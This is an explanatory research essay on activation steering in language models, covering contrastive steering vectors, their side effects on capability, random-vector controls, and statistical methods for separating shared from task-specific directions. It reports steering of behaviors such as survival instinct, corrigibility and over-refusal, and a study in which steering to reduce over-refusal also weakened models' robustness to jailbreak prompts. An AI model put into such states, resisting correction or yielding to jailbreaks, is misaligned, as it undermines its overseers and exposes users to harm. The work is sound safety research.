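# Separating behavior-specific from task-general components in activation steering directions

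## What a steering vector is and what may be mixed into it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A researcher steers the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer. Different vectors can make the model flatter more, refuse more, or write more cheerfully.

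Steering a model toward one behavior usually changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about fifty behaviors each and scored 67 behaviors every time. In 33–50% of the pairs they tested, steering toward one behavior significantly shifted the other. One possible reason is that a steering vector contains more than the part that changes the intended behavior. It may also include directions the model uses for many unrelated tasks and incidental features of the examples the researcher used. If so, subtracting these unwanted parts might remove the side effects and keep the intended behavior.

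### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that initially represents the token) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a researcher can add a vector partway through the model and it will reach the later layers just as an earlier layer's output would.

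The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Single coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same model. The meaningful units are directions and subspaces, where a subspace is all the combinations of a few chosen directions. Layers can keep different information apart by storing it in different subspaces, but they must share a limited number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With so many neurons sharing the stream, it would be surprising if a direction for one behavior had nothing to do with any other.

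### Building the vector and adding it

The usual recipe is difference-in-means: average the activations on examples with the behavior, average them on examples without it, and subtract. The best-known version is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. One of their questions tests corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. It tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents. Answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no. The researchers run the model on the question followed by "A", run it again on the question followed by "B", and record the residual stream at the answer letter each time. Over N such questions the steering vector is

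v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ),

where h₊ᵢ is the activation for the answer that shows the behavior and h₋ᵢ the activation for its opposite. When the model later writes text, they replace h with h + αv at every token position after the prompt. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the team kept α small.

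*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a good mathematical reason to use the mean difference, v. If the same vector must be added to every negative activation, v brings those activations closest on average to their positive partners, measured by squared distance, because the mean minimizes squared error. This makes v optimal for turning the negative examples into the positive ones, including every accidental difference between them, but it does not guarantee that v isolates the behavior. Steering with v can also hurt performance, as it did on refusal questions where the model already favored the right answer, lowering that answer's probability by about 34 percentage points.

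### What subtraction cancels

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) states the recipe's assumption that the two sets of examples differ along the behavior's direction and have the same distribution along unrelated ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum of contributions from behavior, topic, length, format and noise. Then v is the sum of the differences between the two sets' average contributions, and a contribution disappears only if its average is the same in both sets. If 60% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones are about cooking, v contains 0.4 times the cooking direction. Collecting more examples in the same proportions makes the estimate of this 0.4 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

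Both copies in the slang example contain the same question, so the topic cancels. The answer letter differs between the copies, so it doesn't cancel within the pair. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the last token was "A" or "B". The letter's effect averages out only if the behavior's answer is "A" about as often as "B" across the dataset.

Other datasets have looser pairing. In the training data for *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples and the model under study writes the negative ones, in response to different instructions. A difference-in-means vector from these sets can pick up differences between the two models' writing. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common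 fallback when no matched counterexamples exist, which is to subtract the mean of the entire dataset from the mean of the examples with the behavior. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the behavior, the result is exactly (1 − p) times the difference between the mean of those examples and the mean of the rest, so the vector is shorter but has the same direction and the same imbalances.

A steering vector is especially hard to interpret when the model did better on one set of the contrasted examples than on the other. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to say whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" to everything and missed all 4,957 contradictions. They built a vector by subtracting its failures from its successes. Because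 success and failure lined up almost perfectly with the two answer labels, the vector mostly captured a preference for one label rather than better reasoning. When they added it only on the kinds of question the model had failed, accuracy there rose to 100%. When they added it on rules the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" where there was none.

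Style can have a similar effect. For a set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues subtracted the activations on the model's own attempts from those on reference solutions. The resulting vector pointed partly away from working code, contrary to what one would expect. Its cosine with the direction from failing to passing programs was about −0.45. Every passing program differed in syntax from the reference solution, and their explanation is that the vector carried the reference solutions' style.

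### Cosines and projections

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. Picture a sheet of paper on which east is the direction of some topic and north is the direction of the intended behavior. A steering vector that runs 4 units east and 3 units north has length 5, and its cosine with east is 4/5. To project out the topic, subtract the eastward part, which leaves an arrow 3 units long pointing north. In symbols, for a topic direction u of length 1, the cleaned vector is v − u(uᵀv). To project out a subspace, do the same for each of a set of mutually perpendicular directions that span it. (Finding a subspace that many tasks share is a statistical problem of its own.)

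The removed part and the remainder meet at a right angle, so their squared lengths add up to that of the original vector v (here, 16 + 9 = 25). If the removed part holds a fraction ε of the squared length, the remainder has cosine √(1 − ε) with v. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how little its own cleaning step alters a vector. With ε = 0.04, the cosine is still 0.98, even though the removed part is a fifth as long as v.

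The behavior and topic directions are perpendicular on this sheet, but real ones don't have to be. If the behavior direction pointed northeast, projecting out the topic direction, east, would remove half of its squared length.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested projection on a contamination they had introduced deliberately. For ten concepts, they built two training sets of equal size, one with a natural spread of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The vector from the skewed set (the concept's mean minus the average of all the concept means) had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the vector from the balanced set. Projecting out the topic direction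 raised the score to 0.583. This is clear evidence that a skewed set of examples can spoil a vector and that projection can repair it, though here the researchers knew exactly which direction to remove.

### Three components

The mixture hypothesis says that a steering vector is a sum,

v = b + g + n.

Here b is the behavior-specific component, which changes the intended behavior and little else. The task-general component g lies along directions the model uses across many unrelated tasks. The nuisance component n comes from incidental features of the examples, such as topic, length or format.

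This equation is a hypothesis about v. Any vector can be written as a sum of three others in infinitely many ways, so the equation is meaningful only when a researcher adds outside information: activations from other tasks to locate g, better-controlled examples to locate n, and tests of behavior to locate b. The three components are also defined by different criteria (an effect, a location and an origin), so one part of v can fit two definitions. For example, the label preference that Yuan and Vlachos found came from an imbalance in the examples, yet it can shift answers on any task with the same labels. For some behaviors, b may be close to zero because the model produces them entirely through general-purpose directions.

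Existing evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This would happen if they shared b and differed in n, but also if the model had several routes to the same behavior. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, elaboration versus terseness, explains about 64% of the variance in their table of steering effects. This suggests a shared component, but the pattern is in the models' outputs, and different directions could produce it. About half of the significant side effects also stayed largely unchanged after the researchers removed the pattern.

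### What a component can do when the steering is weak

Let s be any score that depends on the activation h, for example the log-probability of the right answer to an arithmetic problem. Its gradient ∇s is the direction in activation space along which s rises fastest. For small α,

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α ∇s·v = s(h) + α(∇s·b + ∇s·g + ∇s·n).

A component therefore affects a score only if the score's gradient has a nonzero part along that component. If g is perpendicular to the arithmetic gradient, weak steering along g has almost no effect on the arithmetic score, however many tasks use g. A short component can have a large effect if the score changes steeply in its direction. The gradient also varies between inputs, so a component can raise a score on some inputs, lower it on others, and appear harmless on average.

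Ong and colleagues apply a similar idea to forecast the side effects of steering. They use ordinary, unsteered text to learn a linear map W from the steered layer to a later one, and a linear probe r that detects a given behavior at the later layer. They forecast the side effect as the inner product of Wv with r. This equals the inner product of v with Wᵀr, so Wᵀr takes the place of the gradient. Among the largest predicted side effects, the forecast direction of change was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. They also found that scores changed almost linearly with steering strength, as long as the text stayed coherent.

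The first-order approximation fails when α is large. The next term is ½α² vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of s, its curvature. Doubling α doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order one. The second-order term also contains products such as bᵀHg, so the effect of removing g depends on what remains. Azizi and colleagues looked for the 15 directions in which a model's behavior curves most sharply. The part of their CAA vectors along these directions accounted for only 1–5% of the squared length, but steering with that part alone moved the behavior the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer.

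### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Three claims need separate evidence: that v overlaps directions that many tasks use, that this overlap causes the side effects, and that removing it leaves the intended behavior intact.

Overlap is a geometric measure of how much of v lies in the shared subspace, compared with the amount expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64 (0.016), so even a cosine of 0.1 would be well above chance.

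To show that the overlap causes side effects, researchers have to remove the shared part and see whether the side effects shrink, then remove an equally large part elsewhere and see whether they don't. Similarity between vectors is a poor substitute for this test. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other in both directions, 18–26% did so with opposite signs. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. These findings leave open whether a shared subspace causes the side effects.

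Projecting out g may also weaken the intended behavior. To first order, it reduces the behavior by α times the inner product of g with the behavior's gradient, which need not be zero. In the experiment by Yuan and Vlachos, raising the output score of one label had the same effect as the steering vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. Projecting out the label direction would probably remove both the damage and the apparent repair. Projection also shortens the vector, which weakens all its effects, so a fair test has to compare the original and cleaned vectors at strengths that produce the same amount of the intended behavior.

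## How much capability steering costs, and whether direction or size is to blame

Steering could damage a model for two reasons. The vector may point partly along directions that other tasks use, as the mixture hypothesis says, or it may be too large, so that any vector of the same length would do similar damage. The difference matters when cleaning a steering vector, because projection also shortens it. If size is the whole problem, reducing the steering strength would work just as well.

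### The cost under a fixed budget

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how far CAA can move a behavior before the model loses more than a set amount of accuracy. It tests four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs. Raj measured accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text).

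Raj first chose the layer, using only behavior scores. Each score was the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behavior, out of two possible answers. Raj tried strengths of 1 and −1 at every layer and found the layer where the two scores differed most. Raj then tested nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and the surrounding ones, nine layers in all, and chose the layer with the largest combined gain from steering toward the behavior and away from it.

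Raj considered capability only after choosing the layer. For each strength at that layer, Raj estimated the change in accuracy on each of three benchmarks and took the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A strength was allowed if all three lower bounds stayed within a loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj picked the allowed strength with the largest behavioral gain, or zero if no other strength helped, then froze the layer and strength and retested them on new questions. An intervention passed if its behavioral gain was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks were still within budget. Raj did not retry interventions that failed.

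Each budget gives 56 cases (four models, seven behaviors, two directions). With a budget of 1 point, only 24 cases had a nonzero strength, and 9 of those survived (37.5%). With 3 points, 40 of 55 survived (72.7%), and with 5 points, 43 of 56 (76.8%). The behavioral gains averaged 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 cases kept their behavioral gain, so nearly all the failures were in capability.

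Some of those failures are probably statistical noise. Suppose steering flips 6% of a benchmark's 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the lower confidence bound on the change is more than a point below zero. Interventions that passed the first time did so partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. Raj acknowledges that low survival at the 1-point threshold may partly reflect these conservative bounds. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point.

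The losses outside the protected benchmarks are more worrying. Raj found that the interventions chosen under the 3-point budget lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by an average of 10.24 points. They also raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 6.63% on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Braun notes that Panickssery and colleagues found MMLU losses of only a couple of points at strengths of 1 and −1. A small loss on multiple-choice questions evidently doesn't guarantee a small loss on problems that take several steps of reasoning.

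The confidence interval for the GSM8K loss excluded zero in only 14 of the 56 cases. But Raj used just 64 questions, so each one changes the score by 1.6 points. If steering changes whether a fifth of the answers are right, the interval for a single case extends about 11 points either way, so it could include zero even if the loss were ten points. The average is more reliable than any single case, but every case used the same 64 questions, so an unrepresentative set would have biased them all.

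For a given kind of steering vector, larger vectors did more damage. Raj divided the length of each added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer, which makes strengths comparable across models. This relative size had a rank correlation of 0.819 with the loss in text prediction and 0.572 with the loss on GSM8K. These correlations can't show whether a random vector of the same size would have done as much harm.

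### What the random controls tested

Raj did use random vectors, but to ask a different question: whether the *behavioral* gain depends on direction. There were 109 distinct nonzero interventions across the three budgets, and Raj compared each with twenty vectors of each of the following kinds:

- **Norm-matched:** a random direction with the same length as the steering vector, added at the same strength.
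- **Label-shuffled:** a vector built from the same pairs of examples, except that the positive and negative examples in each pair trade places with probability one half. Raj rescaled it to the original length.
- **Off-target-KL-matched:** a random direction whose strength Raj adjusted until it disturbed the model's output on 48 prompts about other behaviors about as much as the steering vector did. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here the next-token probabilities with and without steering.

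The steering vectors raised the intended behavior by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero. Averages can hide large effects, though, because a random vector is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so first-order effects cancel even if individual random vectors have large ones. The strongest controls are therefore a better comparison. The steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its norm-matched controls in 105 of 109 cases, of its KL-matched controls in 92, and of its label-shuffled controls in 79. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because there were only twenty controls of each kind, but they still make it very unlikely that the gains come from size alone.

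Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue convincingly in *SteerCheck* that the shuffled vectors did better than the other controls because shuffling often leaves much of the original direction in place. They built a CAA vector against sycophancy for Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 alternatives, 320 of them shuffled. They scaled every vector to cause about the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Only four shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, and their cosines with it were between 0.80 and 0.93.

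The reason is simple geometry. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and u the direction of their average. A shuffled vector is (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Its component along u typically has size rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs, and its total length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine is the ratio of the two, so √n cancels, and the typical cosine is about

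A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

Using more examples therefore doesn't make shuffled vectors less similar to the real one. In this experiment A was 0.61, and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of dataset, layer and Qwen model, the spread was never below 0.44. When a steering vector does no better than its shuffled controls, the reason may be that the controls include near copies of it.

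Luo and colleagues also explain why matching vectors by length is not always fair. For small pushes, adding a vector v scaled by c causes a KL divergence of about ½c²vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the output probabilities respond in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so a random vector might look harmless because it lies mostly along directions that barely affect the output. Matching the vectors by KL divergence instead removes this difference.

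Even so, random directions in their experiment moved the sycophancy score 26.5% as far as the CAA vector did, on average, at equal KL divergence. First-order effects should cancel here, as they do in Raj's averages, so this shift probably comes from the curvature of the score, meaning a general response to being disturbed. Vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the CAA vector produced 73% of its effect. Direction matters a great deal, but the CAA direction is far from the only one that works. These results cover one behavior at one layer of one model.

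These controls don't show whether the direction or the size of the steering vector causes the capability loss, because neither Raj nor Luo and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy under their random directions. Raj's experiment would need only a small addition to test this, which is to run MMLU and GSM8K with the norm-matched random vectors and see whether the losses are smaller. The strengths Raj used for KL matching could also help. If the random vectors had to be much longer than the steering vector to produce the same KL divergence, then the steering vector is more disruptive for its length.

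### Damage at equal length

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, is the largest comparison of side effects and comes close to this test. Yang, Jiang and colleagues used their SteerScope evaluation suite to test 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models. They scored how clearly each response expressed a target concept and tracked eleven possible side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, math and safety. Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. The method with the best trade-off at high strength, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised concept expression by 1.2 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while the eleven measures worsened by an average of 11 to 12% of their ranges. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing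 more side effects.

One of their controls is a difference-in-means vector built from randomly divided examples. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the real difference-in-means vector lowered the relevance and fluency of responses by about 0.26 points each on the same 0–2 scale, while the random one lowered them by 0.012 and 0.004. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the losses were 0.38 and 0.14 for the real vector and 0.016 and 0.026 for the random one. This would be strong evidence that direction is to blame if the two vectors had the same length, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether they did. If they didn't rescale them, the random vector would be much shorter, because the averages of two random halves of a dataset are nearly equal. The steering is also meant to bring an unrelated concept into the response, which naturally leaves less of the response about the question and so lowers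 its relevance.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) steered GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, with the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". A random vector of the same length changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The random vector had no visible effect on the text at ordinary strength, and shifted the outputs noticeably only at ten times that strength. If this holds for current models, a random vector does more general damage than a steering vector of equal length, which weakens the case that the steering vector's direction causes the loss of capability. However, a change in token probabilities isn't the same as a loss of capability, and the experiment covers only one concept.

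Reversing a vector gives a cleaner comparison, because v and −v have exactly the same length. Write Δ(α) for the change in some score when the strength is α. To second order,

½[Δ(α) − Δ(−α)] ≈ α∇s·v, and ½[Δ(α) + Δ(−α)] ≈ ½α²vᵀHv,

where ∇s is the gradient of the score and H its curvature, as before. If only size mattered, v and −v would have the same effect and the first expression would be zero. Yang and colleagues ran this test with MMLU on the smaller Gemma model. Some weak steering vectors *improved* its accuracy, and reversing them removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. So direction does affect capability, at least when the steering is weak. This is just what one would expect if some steering vectors have a component along directions that MMLU questions use, though it would also happen if a concept merely made one answer letter more likely.

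Some damage looks the same whether the model is steered toward a behavior or away from it. When Raj had the models write free text, an AI judge rated their hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and at about 2.08 with steering either toward or away from hallucination. The second expression dominates here, which fits a general disturbance. Size alone may not be responsible, since the curvature term vᵀHv also depends on direction. The test used only 24 prompts per behavior, so the increase may be partly noise.

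The most direct evidence comes from *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which split a steering vector into two parts and tested each separately. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read by comparing a query with a key for each token, and steering can shift its attention away from the tokens that matter. To prevent this, the paper's method, SKOP, removes the part of the vector that lies in a subspace built from these keys. The test steered the 20% of attention heads most at risk in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The removed part alone raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by only 1.7 points, but it lowered the model's general performance by 18.4 points, 63% of the loss from the full vector.

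The two parts differ in length, which could explain that result, so the researchers also compared the removed part with the full vector at equal length. The removed part then steered about as well as the full vector but reduced general performance more, to 28.2. Size can't explain that difference, because the two vectors had the same length. The researchers tested only one model and one strength, and they steered individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. They also chose the harmful subspace for its effect on attention, so the experiment supports the idea of removing a harmful component but doesn't show that many tasks share that component.

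### The length of the steered activation

The word "size" can refer to two things: the length of the vector that a researcher adds, and the length of the activation that results. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the activation's length from its direction in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They write an activation x with length r as a combination of the steering direction s and a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1, and replace it with

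y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w).

Here γ is the cosine between the new activation and the steering direction, and β is the factor by which the activation's length changes. Ordinary steering changes both at once, by amounts that differ from token to token. This formula let the researchers change one while holding the other fixed.

Direction carried almost all the information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the three concepts studied. Simple classifiers did about as well when every activation was rescaled to the same length, and did little better than chance when given only the length. But length strongly affected the quality of the text. With strong steering (γ = 0.7), increasing β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the intended effect by at most about 2.5 points. Keeping the length constant, which some steering methods do to protect the model, was worse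 than letting it grow.

This result counts against the simplest version of the size explanation, in which damage depends on how far steering moves the activation. If an activation has length 1 and starts perpendicular to s, rotating it to γ = 0.7 at constant length moves it a distance of 0.76. Rotating it to the same angle while letting its length grow to 1.2 moves it farther, 0.85, but produces better text. Reaching that angle by ordinary addition moves it farther still, 0.98, but also did less damage than pure rotation, with lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy.

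Pure rotation and addition differ in how they affect the rest of the activation. Rotation shrinks the part along w to 71% of its original length, while addition leaves it unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can carry more information besides the steered concept. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also used only difference-in-means directions and no random ones, so we can't tell from their results whether a behavior's direction is more harmful than any other.

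When an experiment cleans a steering vector, matching the cleaned vector's length to the original's isn't quite enough, because two vectors of equal length can leave activations of different lengths, depending on how each one lines up with the existing activation. A careful comparison should report the lengths of both the vectors and the resulting activations.

### Damage close to the target

General benchmarks may also miss the damage that steering does. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) distinguishes three kinds of specificity, the extent to which steering changes only what it should. General specificity means preserving unrelated abilities and fluency, control specificity means preserving closely related behavior, and robust specificity means preserving that related behavior under unusual or adversarial inputs.

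Their example is over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They steered four small models to refuse less and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. With the difference-in-means vector, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 92% of the harmless requests, up from 84%, but its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.93. When they added jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27. All four models lost some robustness to jailbreaks under every method tested.

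Goyal and Daumé conclude that general abilities largely survived, since only one of their twenty combinations of model and method produced a statistically significant loss. But each test had only 500 questions, so they could not distinguish even a 7-point drop in Llama's MMLU accuracy under the difference-in-means vector from chance. If real, that drop would exceed the largest loss that Raj's study allowed. Their results are much better evidence that steering does damage near the target than that it leaves other abilities intact.

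They reasonably attribute the damage to how close harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lie to harmless requests in the models' activations. A vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests will therefore also act on the disguised harmful ones. Even a vector with no nuisance component would have this problem if the model represents the two kinds of request in much the same way.

One of the methods they tested already includes a form of cleaning. It takes the direction for refusing harmless requests, projects out the direction for refusing harmful ones, and removes the resulting direction from the model's activations. On the largest Llama model, this method lowered jailbreak robustness by 25 points, compared with 28 for the difference-in-means vector. The loss was also smaller on Qwen (12 points instead of 16), the smaller Llama (9 instead of 15) and Gemma (10 instead of 16).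 On these last three models, however, the method had a weaker effect on one of the two over-refusal tests and about the same effect on the other. Projection may have helped a little, but most of the loss in robustness remained.

Effects on related behaviors are often called entanglement. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally change others, including SteeringSafety, a benchmark that tracks such effects across nine areas of safety. Their own results show that the damage depends on the input. On the smaller Gemma model, the same difference-in-means vector at the same strength had almost the same effect on the target concept in English as in four other languages. But the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the other languages, and the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61. A fixed vector can evidently be much more harmful on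 some inputs than on others, so a benchmark in one language may understate the damage.

### Whether similar vectors interfere more

If side effects come from shared directions, one might expect vectors that point in similar directions to affect each other's behaviors more. Raj tested this with 1,176 measurements, steering toward each of the seven behaviors and measuring the other six, at seven depths in each of the four models. Each vector's length was 20% of the typical activation's length at its layer, so relative size was the same throughout.

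The cosine between two vectors helped predict whether steering with one would raise or lower the other's behavior, with a rank correlation of 0.290. Raj tried all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven behavior labels and obtained a p-value of about 0.0002, the smallest this test can give. But when Raj ignored the signs and compared only magnitudes, the cosine was almost no help in predicting how large the side effect would be, with a correlation of 0.042 and a p-value of 0.598.

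The first-order formula helps explain this. The cosine between two vectors predicts the side effect well only if the second vector points along the gradient of its own behavior's score, and difference-in-means doesn't ensure this. Two vectors can be almost perpendicular and still interfere, or overlap heavily in a direction that affects neither score. Removing the parts of a vector that resemble other steering vectors therefore doesn't guarantee fewer side effects.

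The side effect depended much more on the layer than on the cosine. It averaged about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, even though every push had the same relative size. Many of the layers that Raj selected for their strong effect on the intended behavior are at or near the 42% depth, so steering seems to have the largest side effects where it works best.

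## How statistics separates shared from private variation

To project the task-general component out of a steering vector, a researcher first has to find the directions that many tasks share. Statisticians have worked on a similar problem for years, mostly with medical data. Given several datasets about the same patients, they want to know which variation appears in all of them and which in only one. *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE) for integrated analysis* (Lock, Hoadley and colleagues, 2011) introduced a widely used method for separating the two.

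Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained*, analyzed Spanish death rates using one table for men and one for women, each with a row for every age group and a column for every year from 1908 to 2002. Both tables show the long fall in mortality and the flu pandemic of 1918, so this variation is shared. The men's table also has private variation, a pattern of its own that stands out during the Spanish Civil War and mostly affects men of military age.

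### The model and its constraints

JIVE writes the table for block k as

X_k = J_k + A_k + E_k,

where J_k is the shared variation, A_k the private variation and E_k noise. Each row of X_k is a feature (here, an age group) and each column is a sample (a year). The blocks must cover the same samples, but their features can be completely different.

The shared part of block k has the form J_k = U_kS. Each row of S is a pattern across the samples, such as a decline in mortality over the years, and S is the same for every block. The matrix U_k gives the strength of each pattern in each feature of block k. For instance, men and women share the long decline in mortality, but the decline was especially strong for women of childbearing age. The private part has the same form, A_k = W_kS_k, but the patterns in S_k are specific to block k.

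Without constraints, the equation has infinitely many solutions. The rank constraint limits the number of patterns to r shared ones and r_k private ones in block k. Otherwise, J_k could equal X_k and all variation would count as shared. The orthogonality constraint, J_kA_kᵀ = 0, makes every shared pattern perpendicular to every private one. Without it, five units of a shared pattern in a block could be split between J_k and A_k in any way that adds up to five, such as three and two. Lock and colleagues note that this constraint doesn't worsen the fit, because any solution can be rewritten to satisfy it. The private patterns of different blocks don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

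Feng and colleagues also require that no pattern lie in the private part of every block, and they prove that a noise-free set of blocks then has exactly one decomposition. In their proof, R_k is the subspace of all patterns formed by combining the rows of block k. Every shared pattern lies in every R_k. If some other pattern also lay in every R_k, subtracting its shared part would leave a remainder perpendicular to all the shared patterns. That remainder would lie in the private part of every block, which the condition forbids. The shared patterns are therefore exactly the intersection of the subspaces R_k. Projecting each block onto this intersection gives J_k, and what remains is A_k.

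This definition is strict, since a pattern found in all blocks but one counts as private. Feng and colleagues encountered this problem when they analyzed four kinds of genetic and protein measurements from 616 breast tumors. They found one pattern in all four blocks and rejected another because it was too weak in the mutation data. A second analysis, on the private parts of the other three blocks, recovered a pattern that distinguished one tumor type from the rest almost perfectly. The same could happen in steering. If nine out of ten tasks use a direction, it counts as private under JIVE's definition, so removing the shared directions from a steering vector would leave it in place.

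### Angle-based JIVE, step by step

The original JIVE algorithm holds the private parts fixed and fits the shared part to what remains after subtracting them from the data. It then holds the shared part fixed and refits the private parts in the same way. It repeats these two steps until the squared error stops falling. Each fit uses a singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses a table as a sum of simple patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping the first r patterns gives the closest approximation of rank r.

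Feng and colleagues replaced this loop with three direct steps, which they illustrate with two artificial blocks, X and Y, that have 100 samples in common. X has 100 features and Y has 10,000, but the values in X are almost 10,000 times as large. The blocks share one pattern. X also has one private pattern and Y has two, and the smallest angle between X's private pattern and those of Y is 45°.

The first step is to reduce each block by SVD, keeping only the patterns that clearly stand out from the noise (two for X and three for Y). For each block, these patterns are mutually perpendicular, have length 1, and form the columns of a matrix V_k. V_k leaves out the strengths of the patterns, so the huge values in X no longer matter.

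They then compare the two subspaces by their principal angles. To find the first principal angle, choose one vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible. To find the next, repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces have a direction in common. In practice, one stacks V₁ᵀ on top of V₂ᵀ and takes the SVD of the result. Each of the leading singular values σ gives an angle φ through

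cos φ = σ² − 1.

For K blocks, σ² is the sum of the squared cosines between a pattern and each of the K subspaces, so it reaches K only if the pattern lies in all of them. Noise keeps even a truly shared pattern from reaching this maximum, so the method needs a threshold. In an earlier version of the work, Feng, Hannig and Marron (2015), *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained*, a nearly identical pair of blocks had principal angles of 10.99° and 47.11°, and noise could plausibly account for angles up to 31.29°. The researchers therefore correctly kept the first direction as shared and rejected the second.

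Before projecting, the method also checks that each shared pattern is strong enough in every block. This check removed the second tumor pattern. The last step is to project each block onto the shared patterns. If P is the projector, the shared part of block k is X_kP. Another SVD, applied to the remainder X_k(I − P), separates the private patterns from the noise.

On the artificial blocks, the angle-based method took 10.8 seconds and the original JIVE took 121 seconds. The original JIVE also put the private pattern of X in the shared part. It gave the right answer when the researchers supplied the correct ranks, so the error came from how it chose the number of patterns to look for.

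### Deciding how many directions are shared
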